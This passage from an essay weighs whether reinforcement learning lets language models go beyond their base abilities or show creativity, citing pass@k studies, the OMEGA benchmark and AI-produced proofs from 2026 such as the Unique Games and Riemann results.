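Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest problems that the base model solved in a school-level set. On the competition problems, they found one for 5 of 6 problems solved by the base model and 4 of 6 solved by the RL-trained model. Luck is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

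But one of the two base-model answers they print as examples of correct reasoning is partly lucky. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method was sound, so this was more than a guess, but the reasoning was not fully correct.

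Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if its final answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, an RL-trained model solved more competition problems than its base model, even when both were allowed many attempts at each problem.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

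In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills. They taught it invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then used RL on problems that needed two operations in a row. Afterwards the model could handle longer chains than any it had practised. Training it to imitate worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

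*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) deals with programming problems that the base model never solved. Rewarding the model for each test it passed, instead of only for passing them all, gave it something to learn from at the start. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, its success rate rose abruptly. The designers supplied the intermediate rewards, much as a trainer rewards a dog for each step towards a trick.

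*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) used a teacher instead. The researchers sampled many attempts to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, added guidance on those problems, and then applied RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from three families. The researchers say the guidance introduced the new patterns and RL consolidated them, which fits Yue and colleagues' view of what RL contributes on its own.

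These replies show that RL can extend what a model can do, at least when the tasks or rewards guide it in stages, but not that ordinary training on right answers usually does so.

For long solutions, it becomes harder to distinguish creating a solution from making it more frequent. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and the base model chooses a workable step half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. If RL raises the chance at each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 13% of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but no feasible amount of sampling would have produced the whole proof. Similarly, AlphaGo's policy network already gave move 37 a small probability, and that was no reason to deny that the program had found something.

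### A test built on Boden's categories

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, adapted Boden's types of creativity into a test of what RL teaches a language model. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates, so they could control what the model practised. They then trained a small model on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three abilities:

- Exploratory: the model practises easy problems and then faces harder ones of the same kind, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides instead of eight.
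- Compositional: the model practises two skills separately and then faces problems that need both.
- Transformative: the new problems resemble the old ones, but the practised method fails or takes far too long.

One transformative problem is about counting words. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do by working through the cases. In the test, it must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. There are now too many cases to work through, and it is much easier to start with all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use a single letter n times.

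RL helped most with exploratory problems. On problems harder than those in training, the model's success rate rose by 53 percentage points for logic puzzles but only 8 for geometry. But after training on the first four levels of problems about common factors, its success rate on the fifth level was 3%, no better than before.

Combining skills was much harder. Training raised the success rate on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, but success on problems that combined two practised skills usually rose by about 6 points or not at all. Sun and colleagues got larger gains of up to 15 points only when the two skills were closely related. Yuan and colleagues got their more favourable result by training on combinations directly, which *OMEGA* deliberately avoided.

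On the transformative problems, the success rate after RL was often 0%. Success on one set rose by 10 percentage points, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only where that method happened to work. On matrix-rank problems, RL raised success by 56 points on the kind the model had practised but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the new kind.

This resembles the *Breakout* agents, which learned to tunnel in one place and kept aiming there. But the training encouraged this habit by rewarding one method a thousand times and never rewarding an alternative. The experiments also used small models, so their failures do not show what larger models can learn from more varied training.

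*OMEGA*'s transformative problems are also less demanding than Boden's term suggests. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, and the model's original training must have included it. The model had to abandon its usual approach, but it didn't have to change the rules of counting. A model that passed would have shown flexibility, but this is far short of inventing non-Euclidean geometry.

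### Hundreds of problems in a day

In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine described the result as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of them, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results for roughly 9%. By Ritchie's standard, which takes a program's failures into account, that rate would be low for a joke generator,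 but it is extraordinarily high for problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

The value of this work is not seriously in doubt. In August, Yuen (2026) responded to an earlier batch in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The batch included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school, and he wrote that he felt the importance of these questions "in my bones".

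In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and he called those solutions "deeply creative". In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, though people came up with the trick itself.

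Another paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, equals zero at infinitely many points in a strip of width 1. The hypothesis is that all these points lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove this without also proving the full hypothesis. Although the result was a great surprise, Leech and colleagues suggest that the method may contain little that is original, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

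### The Unique Games proof

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. This case is nearly the reverse, since many experts already believed the conjecture and the proof was the surprising part.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines what the other must be. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, it is easy to find a solution by choosing a value for one variable, following the constraints to the others, and trying another value if they clash. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture concerns games where some constraints must fail. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which less than 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody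 knows an efficient method.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes it NP-hard, for a range of optimisation problems, to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

Proofs in this area often replace each value with a long string of bits, called a code, which a tester can check by reading only a few entries. In the "long code", value number i becomes a list of the i-th bit of every possible string of a given length. With 20 possible values, the strings have 20 bits and the list has about a million entries. To run a noise test, the tester picks one of these strings, flips each of its bits with a probability of, for example, 5%, and compares the list's entries for the original and altered strings. In a correct long code, the entries differ only 5% of the time, because each depends only on the i-th bit. If the list instead records the majority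 of many bits in each string, they differ about 14% of the time, so the test can detect the error.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper the night it was released. Her husband, Aaronson, published some of her messages. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and called it a crazy recursive construction. The code was neither the long code nor the "short code", a more compact relative. Her claim that the proof's central object is new is stronger than Sauer's, which was about an old trick used in a new place.

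Moshkovitz also complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule this out, and that nobody could read it without help from AI. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code. These were her first impressions, and she or others may later recognise the construction as a variation on something familiar. The proof has a Lean certificate, so OpenAI's model has proved the conjecture whether or not people find the argument illuminating.

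Human researchers were working on the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof reached the field in September, and that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result. This is evidence that research was progressing quickly, but not that anyone else was about to find this code.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

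On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics and credits the proof to Alpöge "working with internal Claude models". Claude is Anthropic's language model.

That wording credits a person who had help from the models. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, instead calls it Anthropic's proof. Neither writer says who chose the approach or had the decisive idea. If Alpöge chose the approach and Claude completed the proof, neither was merely the other's tool, because most mathematicians could not have done either part. If Alpöge only posed the problem, Claude would deserve nearly all the credit for the proof.

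Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson describes this as a central algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The companies proved different lower bounds for the size of the algebraic circuits involved, which are calculations built from additions and multiplications. This suggests that their arguments differ too. Two results on one day are unlikely to be luck. As with Newton and Leibniz's calculus, they also suggest that the problem had come within reach of anyone with a sufficiently powerful model.

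None of these results shows how much RL contributed. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts, and Leech and colleagues object that these summaries are not real records of its reasoning. The results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which allowed for plenty of search. Neither company appears to have published a comparison that separates the effect of RL from those of pretraining, search and human guidance. The pass@k results cannot substitute for such a comparison, because they come from much smaller models and problems with known answers.

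### Are the models just good at finding counterexamples?

One simpler explanation for the wave of results is that models can try huge numbers of cases, so they do best at problems that a single counterexample can settle. If that were the whole explanation, most of the results in OpenAI's October release should be counterexamples.

Leech and colleagues describe most of the model's 372 results in that release as general proofs and count only 78, or 21%, as counterexamples.

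Search could still be the explanation, since a program can also search for a proof. A counterexample is also not necessarily less creative than a general proof. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture drew on a distant field, while some general proofs consist of routine steps. According to djbinder, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. Dozens of results in different fields are better evidence of how widely the models succeed than one famous theorem, which could be a fluke.

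### Have they changed how people think about a problem?

Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that agents built on language models lack transformational creativity looks weaker now than it did in the spring. They had already accepted that these agents can show combinational creativity, which covers Sauer's trick and probably the Erdős counterexample. The Unique Games code is harder to reconcile with their view that such models stay within the space of human ideas, because a leading expert on the problem did not recognise the code.

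Another candidate is the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions in a suitably simple way. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

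Both proofs depart from what specialists had expected. The model had learned from those specialists' papers, so it resembles AlphaGo more than TD-Gammon, which had not learned the human custom it broke. But a defender of Franceschelli and Musolesi could reply that inventing codes is an established practice in complexity theory, since the short code was once new too. A new code would then be a discovery within the existing rules. This reply is reasonable, though by that standard very few theorems by human mathematicians would count as transformational either.

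A more serious doubt concerns what people have learned. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis illustrates this with one of his own favourite theorems, which is very easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. On this view, much of the creative work is finding the concepts, and a proof doesn't serve the purpose of mathematics until someone understands it. Aaronson is more optimistic about the October papers. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in them could use them to do all sorts of new things. Mathematicians had barely begun to do this, though grandmasters have already done something similar with AlphaZero's ideas.

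People also chose the problems, so answering 372 of them does not show that a model can pose one that people would spend decades on. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have to come up with good conjectures as well as prove them. Coming up with good conjectures is close to Hassabis's highest level of creativity, which is inventing a game as good as Go rather than playing it well.

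The best evidence of a new concept may come from number theory. On December 7, Alpöge announced results on many of the field's major problems, and wrote that the key thing "searched for and eventually found was the right definition". A definition that made all these problems tractable would change what mathematicians can express and prove, much as dropping Euclid's fifth axiom did. Woit (2026) quotes the announcement in *The Singularity*, but could not find the definition in any form the next day. It is also unclear from Alpöge's wording whether he or the model found it.
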